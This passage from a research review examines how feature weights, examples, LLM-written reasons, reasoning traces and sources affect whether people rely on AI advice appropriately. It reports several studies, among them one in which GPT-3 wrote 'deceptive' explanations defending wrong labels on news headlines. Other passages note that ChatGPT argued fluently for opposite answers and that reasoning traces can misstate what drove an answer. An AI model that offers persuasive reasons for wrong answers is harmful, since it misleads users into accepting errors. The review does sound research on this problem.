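| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: accuracy in predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |

In the real task, people trusted the AI more when it showed ingredient lists but caught more of its mistakes when it showed similar plates. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Four photographs of fries make that mistake visible at a glance, while the words "sweet potato" would reveal it only to someone who read the list and compared it with the picture. Each person saw only three wrong answers in each format, so the 15-point gap is a rough estimate, but Buçinca and colleagues got the same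 main results when they repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up.

The proxy task alone would not have revealed this gap, because people predicted the AI's output equally well with both formats. The two tasks also produced opposite preferences, with 62% preferring the AI that showed similar plates in the proxy task and 63% preferring the one that listed ingredients in the real task.

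Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People in the proxy task had to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, so they preferred the format that took less effort. They rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. In the real task, people could answer without studying the explanation, and the researchers suspect that many found the lists too much trouble and accepted the AI's answer. People may also have taken a demanding explanation as a sign of a competent AI.

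A small follow-up supports the idea that attention matters. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Talking probably made them study explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. Some still accepted wrong advice because they had not noticed that the four plates showed a different food.

### Examples that helped and examples that misled

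The 26 people in the study by Chen and colleagues also thought aloud. Half of them predicted incomes, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each person judged 16 cases alone and then judged the same 16 with the AI's help. Eight of the AI's predictions were explained with feature weights, and the other eight with two similar cases each. The AI was correct on 10 of the 16 cases.

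In the income task, people were right 61.1% of the time alone, 60.6% with feature weights and 71.1% with examples. In the biography task, the figures were 60.0%, 64.4% and 71.2%. With examples, people did better than they did alone and better than the AI, which was right 62.5% of the time.

Most of the difference between the formats came from the cases the AI got wrong. In those cases, people who saw feature weights were 23 points less accurate on incomes and 24 points less accurate on biographies than when they worked alone. People who saw examples stayed within 3 points of their accuracy alone.

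*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) found a much less encouraging result for examples. In the study, 274 people named the species of bird in 12 photographs, then saw the AI's answers and could change their own. The AI was right about seven of the 12. One group saw no explanation, and each of the others saw highlighted pixels, two similar photographs, or two similar photographs with highlights.

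People who saw similar photographs, with or without highlights, followed more of the correct advice than those who saw only highlighted pixels. But they also kept fewer of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. These effects largely cancelled out, as accuracy rose after the advice by 7.3 points in the group that saw similar photographs without highlights and by 7.2 points in the group that saw no explanation.

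Chen and colleagues did not report RAIR and RSR, but both can be worked out from their breakdown of the decisions.

| Study and task | Explanation | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, incomes | Features | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| | Examples | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Chen and colleagues, biographies | Features | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| | Examples | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Casolin and colleagues, birds | None | 0.41 | 0.89 |
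| | Features | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| | Examples | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| | Both | 0.50 | 0.73 |

In the first study, examples were associated with a lower RAIR and a higher RSR than feature weights, but this pattern was reversed in the second. Neither study is precise enough for a single row to be strong evidence. Each figure from the first study is based on 14 to 24 decisions, and the difference in RSR between examples and highlights in the bird study could be due to chance.

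The two studies also used different baselines. The bird study included a group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation, but Chen and colleagues' baseline was people working alone. Wrong advice misleads some people even without an explanation, so the 23-point drop may be due as much to the wrong answer as to the bars. This makes it less certain that feature weights cause over-reliance, but it cannot explain why the formats ranked in the opposite order in the two studies, since each study also compared the formats with each other.

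The studies also differed in timing. People in the bird study kept or changed an answer they had just given, whereas people in the other study judged all 16 cases before seeing any advice and often did not recognise them the second time. People may be more reluctant to change a recent answer, which could be why RSR is so much higher in the bird study. The ratios were also calculated differently, because Casolin and colleagues worked out both ratios for each person and averaged them, counting anyone with no relevant cases as 50%, whereas the figures for the first study pool everyone's decisions. Neither difference explains the reversal.

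A more likely cause is what the examples contained. Chen and colleagues showed whether the AI had been right about each similar case. Casolin and colleagues left this out so that the examples would not give people more information than the highlights did. Their examples were photographs chosen for similarity to the bird in question, as measured by the model. In 10 of the 12 cases, both photographs showed the species that the AI had named, so when the AI was wrong, people usually saw two pictures of the wrong species that looked like evidence for its answer.

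In the first study, people who were shown similar cases as examples answered correctly despite wrong advice far more often when the AI had also been wrong about both examples. They received wrong advice 78 times. In 23 of those decisions, the AI had been wrong about both examples, and people answered 20 correctly. In the other 55, they answered only 14 correctly. When the AI's advice was right, it had never been wrong about both examples, so people could safely treat two errors as a warning.

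RAIR and RSR do not capture some of the benefit, because they count only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer. On six occasions in the income task, people who saw examples reversed a wrong answer that the AI had also given. In five of those cases, the AI had been wrong about both of the similar people shown as examples.

Such a clear warning would be rarer in ordinary use. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was wrong in six out of 16, but the income model was normally right 81% of the time. If the same share of its errors came with two bad examples as in the study, people would see this warning in about 6% of cases.

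Two other experiments fit this account. In *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), healthy people imagined that they had diabetes and chose insulin doses with an AI's advice. The example-based explanation described one similar situation in which the same advice had proved correct and another in which different advice had proved correct, so the examples never showed the system's mistakes. Both these examples and if-then rules seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong. Neither format improved decisions, although the rules helped people understand the system slightly better. The other experiment, by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than feature weights. Chen and colleagues point out that it used only examples the AI had got right.

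Examples can also expose a mistake without showing the AI's record, as the plates of food did, but only if the mistake is visible. Churros don't look much like fries, but a photograph of the wrong bird may look very similar to the right one. None of these experiments varied the record alone, so the explanation remains a guess. Showing people the same birds with and without the AI's past results would be a good test.

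Casolin and colleagues also asked their participants to guess the AI's answer for four new birds, using only the explanation. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, people who saw examples guessed its answer about 34 points more often than people who saw only highlights. Yet examples had also led people to accept more of the AI's mistakes than highlights had, which is another reason to distrust proxy tasks.

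### How people came to override the AI

Participants' spoken comments help explain why feature weights did so badly. Chen and colleagues found that people overrode the AI when they had a strong hunch about the answer, when something in the explanation clashed with what they knew, or when they saw signs that the AI was unreliable. One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew hauling goods can pay well.

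Feature weights seemed to weaken people's intuitions. In the biographies, the weights appeared as coloured words, and one participant described scanning the colours instead of reading the text. Another said that the highlights made them think less. With examples, people could read the case first and look at the explanation afterwards. When the weights appeared as bars, a few people rejected correct advice that matched their own judgement, mainly because they thought the AI had weighted a feature wrongly.

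People who know little about a subject have no strong hunches and cannot judge feature weights. They can only look for signs of unreliability, so examples should help them most. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples, though this is based on only 40 decisions. Participants were poor judges of which format helped them. Eleven of the 26 preferred feature weights, but seven of those eleven had done better with examples.

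This account is useful, but it comes from a small and unusual group. Almost three-quarters of the participants had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. They also talked through every decision, which probably made them pay more attention to the examples than most users would. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, have since compared language models with the income results to test whether the models can stand in for human participants, but 13 people is a small sample for that purpose.

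### The same weights as text, bars and highlights

The same feature weights can affect people differently depending on how they are displayed. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, once before and once after they saw the AI's advice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15.

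The analysis covers 283 people. Of these, 72 saw no explanation, 74 saw highlights in the table of student data, 63 saw a bar chart, and 74 saw text that ChatGPT wrote from the feature weights. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people who saw text or a bar chart were more likely to switch than people who saw no explanation, but highlights made no significant difference.

Text explanations had the most striking effect on people with no AI experience. They switched to right advice 76.7% of the time and to wrong advice 73.3%, so the text persuaded them almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Experienced people who saw the text switched to right advice 51.1% of the time and to wrong advice 36.9%. They were harder to persuade and somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. With bar charts, however, experienced people switched to wrong advice more often (59.0%) than to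 right advice (53.0%).

Spillner and colleagues do not report how many people in each group had experience with AI. Their overall averages imply that inexperienced people made about a fifth of the relevant decisions. If inexperienced people were spread evenly across the formats, the figures for those in the text format come from around 15 participants, each of whom saw only four pieces of wrong advice. The difference between 73.3% and 36.9% is large enough to take seriously, but another sample could easily give quite different numbers.

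People may also have read little of the explanations. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw it missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One of the texts was about 270 words long, which would take most people more than a minute to read.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it came with the easiest case, where everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed. People had little reason to read on. Across the study, they spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Those who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer, so many of them probably took the task seriously and skipped explanations they didn't need. But if people were persuaded by texts they had only skimmed, the length and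 fluency of a text may matter more than its content.

Two features of the study make it harder to isolate the effect of explanation format. The text explanations added information beyond the weights. One ChatGPT text included speculation that a stable economy might have helped the student find part-time work, which bars and highlights could not convey. The researchers also changed the AI between rounds. People who saw highlights or no explanation got answers that the researchers had fixed in advance, while people who saw text or bar charts got the output of a real model. Some of the apparent effect of format may therefore come from the change of AI.

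Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, avoided the second problem by using the same AI for every format. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied a label and, in some conditions, a written reason, highlights in the praise, or both. Written reasons made people accept more wrong labels and reject fewer right ones, while highlights had no significant effect on either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people also followed the AI more often with a neutral written explanation than with its prediction alone, but they were not significantly more accurate.

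People in the tutoring study spent about six or seven seconds on each judgement when given only the label, and ten to twelve seconds when given a written reason. The written reason did not make them significantly more accurate.

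## Explanations written by language models

The written reasons in the student and tutoring studies came from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chatbots usually give reasons without being asked, such as supporting details for a factual answer or the working for a maths problem. This is probably now the kind of AI explanation that most people see.

### How a written reason differs from a chart

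LIME's bars may be inaccurate, but they depend on the model's behavior because LIME measures the model's output. A language model can write an explanation for an answer without any such measurement. The explanation only has to fit the answer, and it can include facts that had no influence on it.

While preparing an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why one answer to a question was correct, then why the opposite answer was correct. It wrote a fluent paragraph each time. They use "explanation" in the everyday sense of reasons why an answer is right, and do not assume that these reasons describe how the model reached the answer.

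Text written after the answer can also look as if it came first. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used a prompt to condense the raw reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was too long for participants to read, into three short reasons for the final decision. The prompt asked for a first-person narrative written "as if you are figuring things out in the moment", so the result would look like live deliberation even though the prompt already included the decision.

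A language model generates its reasoning trace before its answer, one piece at a time. Each piece can affect what follows, so the trace can change the answer. The trace can still omit or misstate what drove the answer. Traces are long, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users something closer to a summary.

Training may make the text even more persuasive. Psychologists have found that people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their replies, and Kim and colleagues suggest that this preference shapes what chatbots write. If so, training rewards explanations that satisfy people, and chatbots can give such explanations for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a confident tone or greater length raised people's trust.

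### Reasons for right and wrong answers

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI assistant called Theta, and half of these answers were correct. Some of Theta's responses contained only the answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so that participants would need help.

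| Response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column follows from the other two, since half the answers were right. People who saw only the answer did worse than chance because the wrong answer to these questions sounded more likely than the right one.

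Averaged over responses with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by about 9 points and with wrong answers by about 7. The two changes almost cancelled out, so accuracy rose by about one point. Bansal and colleagues found a similar result with written arguments about law-school questions.

When there were no sources, participants rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost identically on how well they justified the answer (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7). Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. The share who wanted to ask one fell from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong answers.

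Kim and colleagues measured whether people agreed with an answer, which might miss a small shift in belief. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured belief directly. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), before and after an AI labelled each headline true or false. About half the participants also saw an explanation, which the researchers had produced by giving GPT-3, an early language model, the headline and having it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…". They called an explanation deceptive if it defended a wrong label, which does not imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

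One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. According to the deceptive one, the headline was true because the organisation had announced a national bus tour for an abortion campaign. Even if there had been a tour, it would not have shown that the event existed.

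A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, or a little over 40% each. People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by wrong labels, but trust did not significantly change the explanations' added effect. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed the headline slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

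Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, a comparison that was not in their registered plan. They suggest this is because falsehoods are more novel and emotional, but the limits of the rating scale offer a simpler interpretation. Someone who rates a true headline 4 on the five-point scale can move up by only one point if the AI agrees, but down by three if it disagrees. If most people's first ratings were on the correct side of the scale, wrong advice would move them further even if its arguments were no better.

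(The earlier version of the study, which Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues published as *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), also covered trivia, and one of its examples has the labels the wrong way round. It treats the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact orange. The results above are for headlines only.)

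### Flaws that people can notice

A fluent explanation can still contain a mistake that reveals the answer is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of about 430 million, which is roughly half.

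People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations were inconsistent, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Some participants clearly checked the arithmetic, but 69.7% is still high for answers contradicted by their own explanations, and it is only slightly below the 73.2% for wrong answers with no explanation. The comparison also depends on just three questions, which people might have found easier for other reasons.

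Danry and colleagues studied how the logical validity of explanations affects belief in headlines. They called an explanation logically valid if its being true would guarantee that the headline's label was right. Invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines, but the study found no significant difference for true headlines. The researchers recommend teaching people to recognise faulty logic. This might help, but it would not protect people from valid explanations based on invented facts.

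### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Both experiments compared a written reason with no reason, so they cannot show whether some kinds of explanation work better than others. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds. DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning traces are public, answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they had little chance of verifying an answer themselves.

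Each participant judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were correct, earning 25 cents for each right judgement. The AI was right on four of the eight. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. There were five conditions, with 25 people in each:

- the answer only
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by another model
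- the answer with a one-sided explanation of why it was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not

A third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of R1's reasoning.

Accuracy here means how often people judged the AI correctly. Because half the AI's answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from their accuracy and the share of right answers they accepted:

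wrong answers accepted = 100% + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

| Condition | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53.3% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% | 43.9% |
| Trace summary | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52.2% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55.2% | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

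(Palod and colleagues also report the accepted wrong answers directly. Those figures differ from the derived ones by little more than a point.)

In Palod and colleagues' table, traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as two-sided explanations did. Accuracy was the same in both conditions, and people accepted right answers about 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 8 points when they saw only the answer. Discrimination, measured by d′, was about 0.58 with traces and 0.54 with two-sided explanations. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

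People who saw either two-sided explanations or summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, although the fall in wrong answers accepted was tiny for summaries. This pattern is therefore not unique to two-sided explanations. People were more cautious with two-sided explanations than with traces, accepting about 57% of all answers compared with about 66%.

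Whether caution is an advantage depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 80% of the time and people reacted in the same way, those who saw traces would judge about 70% of its answers correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw two-sided explanations. Accepting every answer would be correct 80% of the time. Two-sided explanations would be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

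Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, it was highest when people saw no explanation and lower with every kind of text, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that traces and one-sided explanations increase it. One-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers even more, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell.

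The statistical tests settle little. They compare each of the other conditions with two-sided explanations:

- Two-sided explanations led to higher accuracy than the answer alone (p = 0.032), but not than traces (p = 0.933), summaries or one-sided explanations.
- People accepted significantly fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones (p = 0.017). The difference from the answer alone was not significant (p = 0.156).

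These are the only two significant results among twelve comparisons of people's judgements. A simpler calculation puts the change in accuracy, compared with showing the answer alone, between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 17. Palod and colleagues did not test traces or one-sided explanations against the answer alone, so the claim that these made things worse than no explanation is untested. The best-supported finding is the difference between explanations that argue one side and those that argue both.

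An example suggests why two-sided explanations might not help more. R1 correctly found that an integral equals π²/4 − 2. The case against this answer listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as misusing a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong and ending up with π²/4 + 2, but identified no actual error. The prompt demanded objections to every answer, so objections did not indicate a mistake, and participants had to judge whether they were sound. Bansal and colleagues had likewise shown people an argument for the AI's second choice without significantly improving their accuracy.

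Prior knowledge may also matter. Before each problem, participants reported whether they could solve it. Those who said they knew the answer did best with the AI's answer alone (80.0%) and worst with two-sided explanations (61.5%). Those who thought they might solve it with more time did best with two-sided explanations (64.0%). Those who said they could not solve it at all did slightly better with traces (58.9%) than with two-sided explanations (56.7%). The paper does not give the size of these groups, so the differences may be noise.

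### What people made of the traces

After each judgement, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. A different model wrote the one-sided explanations after seeing only the problem and the answer. The traces, rated least helpful, were the only texts R1 produced while working towards its answers. Ratings like these measure whether people feel they understand, which is a poor guide to faithfulness.

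The traces were probably hard to read. They gave the working in detail, went back to check earlier steps, and ended with remarks about how to format the answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), different groups of people read R1's traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or traces that an algorithm had generated to be correct. R1's own traces took the most mental effort to read and caused the most frustration.

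A confusing trace may still be useful. When participants in Palod and colleagues' study found a trace helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. These percentages imply that the AI was wrong in 51 of the 113 cases with a helpful trace, and that people accepted 43 of those wrong answers. In the 87 cases with an unhelpful trace, the AI was wrong 49 times, and people accepted 11 of the wrong answers.

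The AI was wrong in 56% of the cases where participants rated the trace unhelpful, compared with 45% of the others. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign that the AI was wrong, but people reacted to it much more strongly than that difference justified. This would explain how traces could be both persuasive and somewhat informative. However, participants rated the trace after deciding whether the answer was right, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

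None of these experiments had participants identify the step where an error occurred, which would show whether they had checked the reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes measuring this.

### Sources and evidence

Unlike the explanations discussed so far, a link or document lets people check the model's facts against another source. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations had failed to make people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Adding links when no explanation was present did both, raising agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowering agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%.

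Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers back to 76.9%, undoing most of the reduction that sources alone had produced. People who had both may have felt less need to check the answers. They opened a source slightly less often than people who had only sources, although this difference could be due to chance.

In either case, most people did not check the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and only 45 opened one every time they could. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who had none. The people who chose to open sources may have been more careful to begin with, yet even they accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The links were also better than a chatbot's sources often are, because the researchers had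 confirmed that they were real and relevant.

In their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues made checking easier by putting two evidence documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, and 64% opened both for every claim. The researchers think the convenience encouraged people to open the documents, and that people may also have taken fact-checking more seriously than trivia.

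One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and how certain the AI was.

| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Followed right advice | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

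People read less of the evidence when they had an explanation, presumably because the explanation described it. But the type of explanation did not significantly affect how often they followed the AI (p = 0.164), whether its advice was right or wrong. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that written explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can see the evidence.

That is possible, but the experiment cannot establish it, because every group had the evidence. Testing it would require a group that saw explanations without the evidence. The study could also have missed a modest effect. People who saw verdict explanations accepted right advice slightly more often, by 3 percentage points, and wrong advice by 4, a pattern Kim and colleagues found on a larger scale. People accepted wrong advice about 36% of the time here, against roughly 77% in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but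 this does not show that the evidence alone made the difference, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that mislead people, and Warren and colleagues offered "Do more research" as an easy way to decline.

Uncertainty explanations were meant to make people more critical by showing where the evidence supported or contradicted a claim. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The AI judged this false, with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation stated clearly that the claim misquoted a passage saying a well-placed windmill could generate the energy used to build it within three years. The uncertainty explanation noted that the AI was less certain because "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim. Some participants found such explanations contradictory and confusing, which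 may be why the explanations made so little difference.

The study's findings on trust are less reliable than its findings on behavior. Warren and colleagues report that people who trusted the AI more followed it more often (a correlation of 0.43 across all participants), but they also report negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These figures cannot all be right, because the groups hardly differed in trust or in how often they followed the AI. One set may have the wrong sign. The link between low trust and greater use of evidence is not an independent result, because it comes from the same experiment, which Sun's thesis reprints.

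## When the advice or the explanation is wrong

An AI can give correct advice for a bad reason, or support wrong advice with true facts. Most of the experiments so far compared correct advice with wrong advice and used whatever explanations came with it, so they could not show how much of the damage came from the advice and how much from the explanation. A few studies have varied both.

### Four combinations

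Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, gave a name to each combination of advice and explanation:

| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing | Misleading |
| Right advice | Confusing | Convincing |

In each example, an AI suggested one finding on a chest X-ray, such as pneumonia, and explained it with a heatmap, a sentence in the style of a radiologist's report, or both. Radiologists had rated the medical accuracy of all the explanations, and the higher-rated half counted as good.

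In one example, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and gave poor explanations for it. Clinicians who saw the explanations caught the mistake more often than clinicians who saw only the suggestion. The poor explanations helped them recognize that the suggestion was wrong, as designers had hoped.

In the confusing example, the AI was right that the patient had breathed food or liquid into the lungs, but its explanations were again poor. They discouraged clinicians from following good advice, so clinicians who saw them did worse than those who saw no explanations.

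In the misleading example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and the radiologists had rated its explanations highly. An explanation can correctly describe a pale patch on an X-ray and still attribute it to the wrong cause, because bleeding, infection and fluid can all produce similar patches. Clinicians who saw these explanations were more likely to agree with the AI.

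In the convincing example, the AI correctly identified pneumonia and explained it well. Accuracy was high, especially with text.

### X-rays explained with text, heatmaps or both

The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 images: 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with an added heatmap, 20 with added text and 20 with both. They said whether the finding was "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The AI was correct on 70% of the images. Participants believed they were working with four different AI systems, although the same model made all the suggestions. The best-performing fifth of participants earned double pay.

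Average accuracy over all the images did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues analyzed correct and incorrect advice separately.

When the advice was wrong, people who saw text alone were 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw text with a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw a heatmap alone. The worst case was wrong advice with a good text explanation, which made people about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did. People were also more forgiving of poor explanations when these were text alone. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, people who saw text alone were 6.6 points more accurate than people who saw a heatmap alone, and 5.7 points more accurate than people who saw both. Overall, people agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone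 and 63.8% of the time in the other conditions.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations increased reliance on the AI, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

The combination of text and heatmap did best when correct advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one.

| Explanation | Accuracy when explanation and advice matched |
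|---|---|
| None | 77.3% |
| Text | 76.5% |
| Heatmap | 79.1% |
| Both | 83.6% |

(Kayser and colleagues give the figure for text and the gaps between the conditions, from which the other figures follow.)

The combination's 6.3-point lead over no explanation remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while some of the study's other effects did not. When the explanation did not match the advice, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps and by 3.9 points with the combination, although the second drop could be due to chance (p = 0.06). So the combination seems to have made people more sensitive to the quality of an explanation, which helps or harms depending on the advice.

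Kayser and colleagues suggest that people combined the visual and written clues. For example, a sentence that places the problem at the base of the left lung is easier to doubt if the heatmap colours a different area. Participants' usefulness ratings after each image also suggest that they used inaccurate heatmaps as a warning. When they rightly disagreed with the AI, they rated less accurate heatmaps as more useful, but they did not do this with text explanations.

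Participants nevertheless liked text best. When they ranked the four systems, text had an average rank of 1.85, the combination 2.05, no explanation 2.98 and heatmaps 3.11. About as many people put the combination first as put text first, but hardly anyone put text last. They also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

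People may value an adviser's reasons even when they reject its advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the family, with replies from three AI advisers. A questionnaire on personal values determined which replies suited each person. Asked which adviser they would consult, people chose the one whose reasons fitted their values but whose recommendation did not 40% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than the one that matched them on both. This preference weakened when they imagined giving the adviser a task. The dilemmas have no right answer, so the experiment could not test whether people catch mistakes. But the result is another reason not to treat people's liking for explanations as a sign that explanations improve decisions.

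In the X-ray study, the researchers had radiologists rate the explanations that the model produced, instead of writing a good and a poor explanation for the same image. Images with poor explanations may therefore also have been harder to read, a problem that is hard to avoid with a real model. The analysis adjusts for the difficulty of each image, but an experiment that assigned good and poor explanations at random would be more convincing.

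### Birds, descriptions and photographs

In Morrison and colleagues' bird study, each of the 136 participants judged 12 birds, three for each of the four combinations, so the AI was right on six of them. About half of the participants saw a one-sentence description of the bird. The others saw the three photographs that the model had found most similar, without species names.

A description counted as incorrect if any part of it contradicted a bird guide's information about the species the AI had named. One description gave a cerulean warbler a grey head, which the species does not have. A set of photographs counted as incorrect if at least two of the three showed a different species from the AI's label. In one case, the AI correctly labelled a Nashville warbler but showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

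This rule compares the explanation with the AI's label rather than with the bird in the picture, so when the label is wrong, an explanation that shows the right species counts as incorrect. For example, the AI labelled one Tennessee warbler "orange-crowned warbler" and showed three photographs of Tennessee warblers as its explanation.

To measure the effect of incorrect explanations, Morrison and colleagues calculated RAIR and RSR separately for correct and incorrect explanations and took the differences:

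DoR(RAIR) = RAIR with correct explanations − RAIR with incorrect explanations

DoR(RSR) = RSR with correct explanations − RSR with incorrect explanations

DoR stands for "deception of reliance", though nobody intended to deceive anyone. A positive number means that people relied on the AI more appropriately when the explanation was correct. A negative number means that they did so when it was incorrect. The researchers also combined the two differences into a single distance:

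DoR = √(DoR(RAIR)² + DoR(RSR)²)

| Group and format | DoR(RAIR) | DoR(RSR) | Combined DoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, photographs | +0.16 | −0.28 | 0.32 |
| Experts, descriptions | small | +0.09 | 0.11 |
| Non-experts, photographs | +0.26 | near 0 | 0.26 |
| Non-experts, descriptions | +0.03 | near 0 | 0.06 |

(The entries in words follow from the other figures in the same row.)

The largest effect was among experts who had named a bird correctly and then saw a wrong label from the AI. They kept their own answer in 29% of these cases when the photographs were correct, meaning that they showed the species the AI had wrongly named, and in 57% when the photographs were incorrect. The correct photographs looked like evidence for the AI's mistake. Casolin and colleagues' bird photographs probably misled people in the same way.

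Correct photographs also made people accept right labels more often. This effect was clear for non-experts (p = 0.01) and weaker for experts (p = 0.10).

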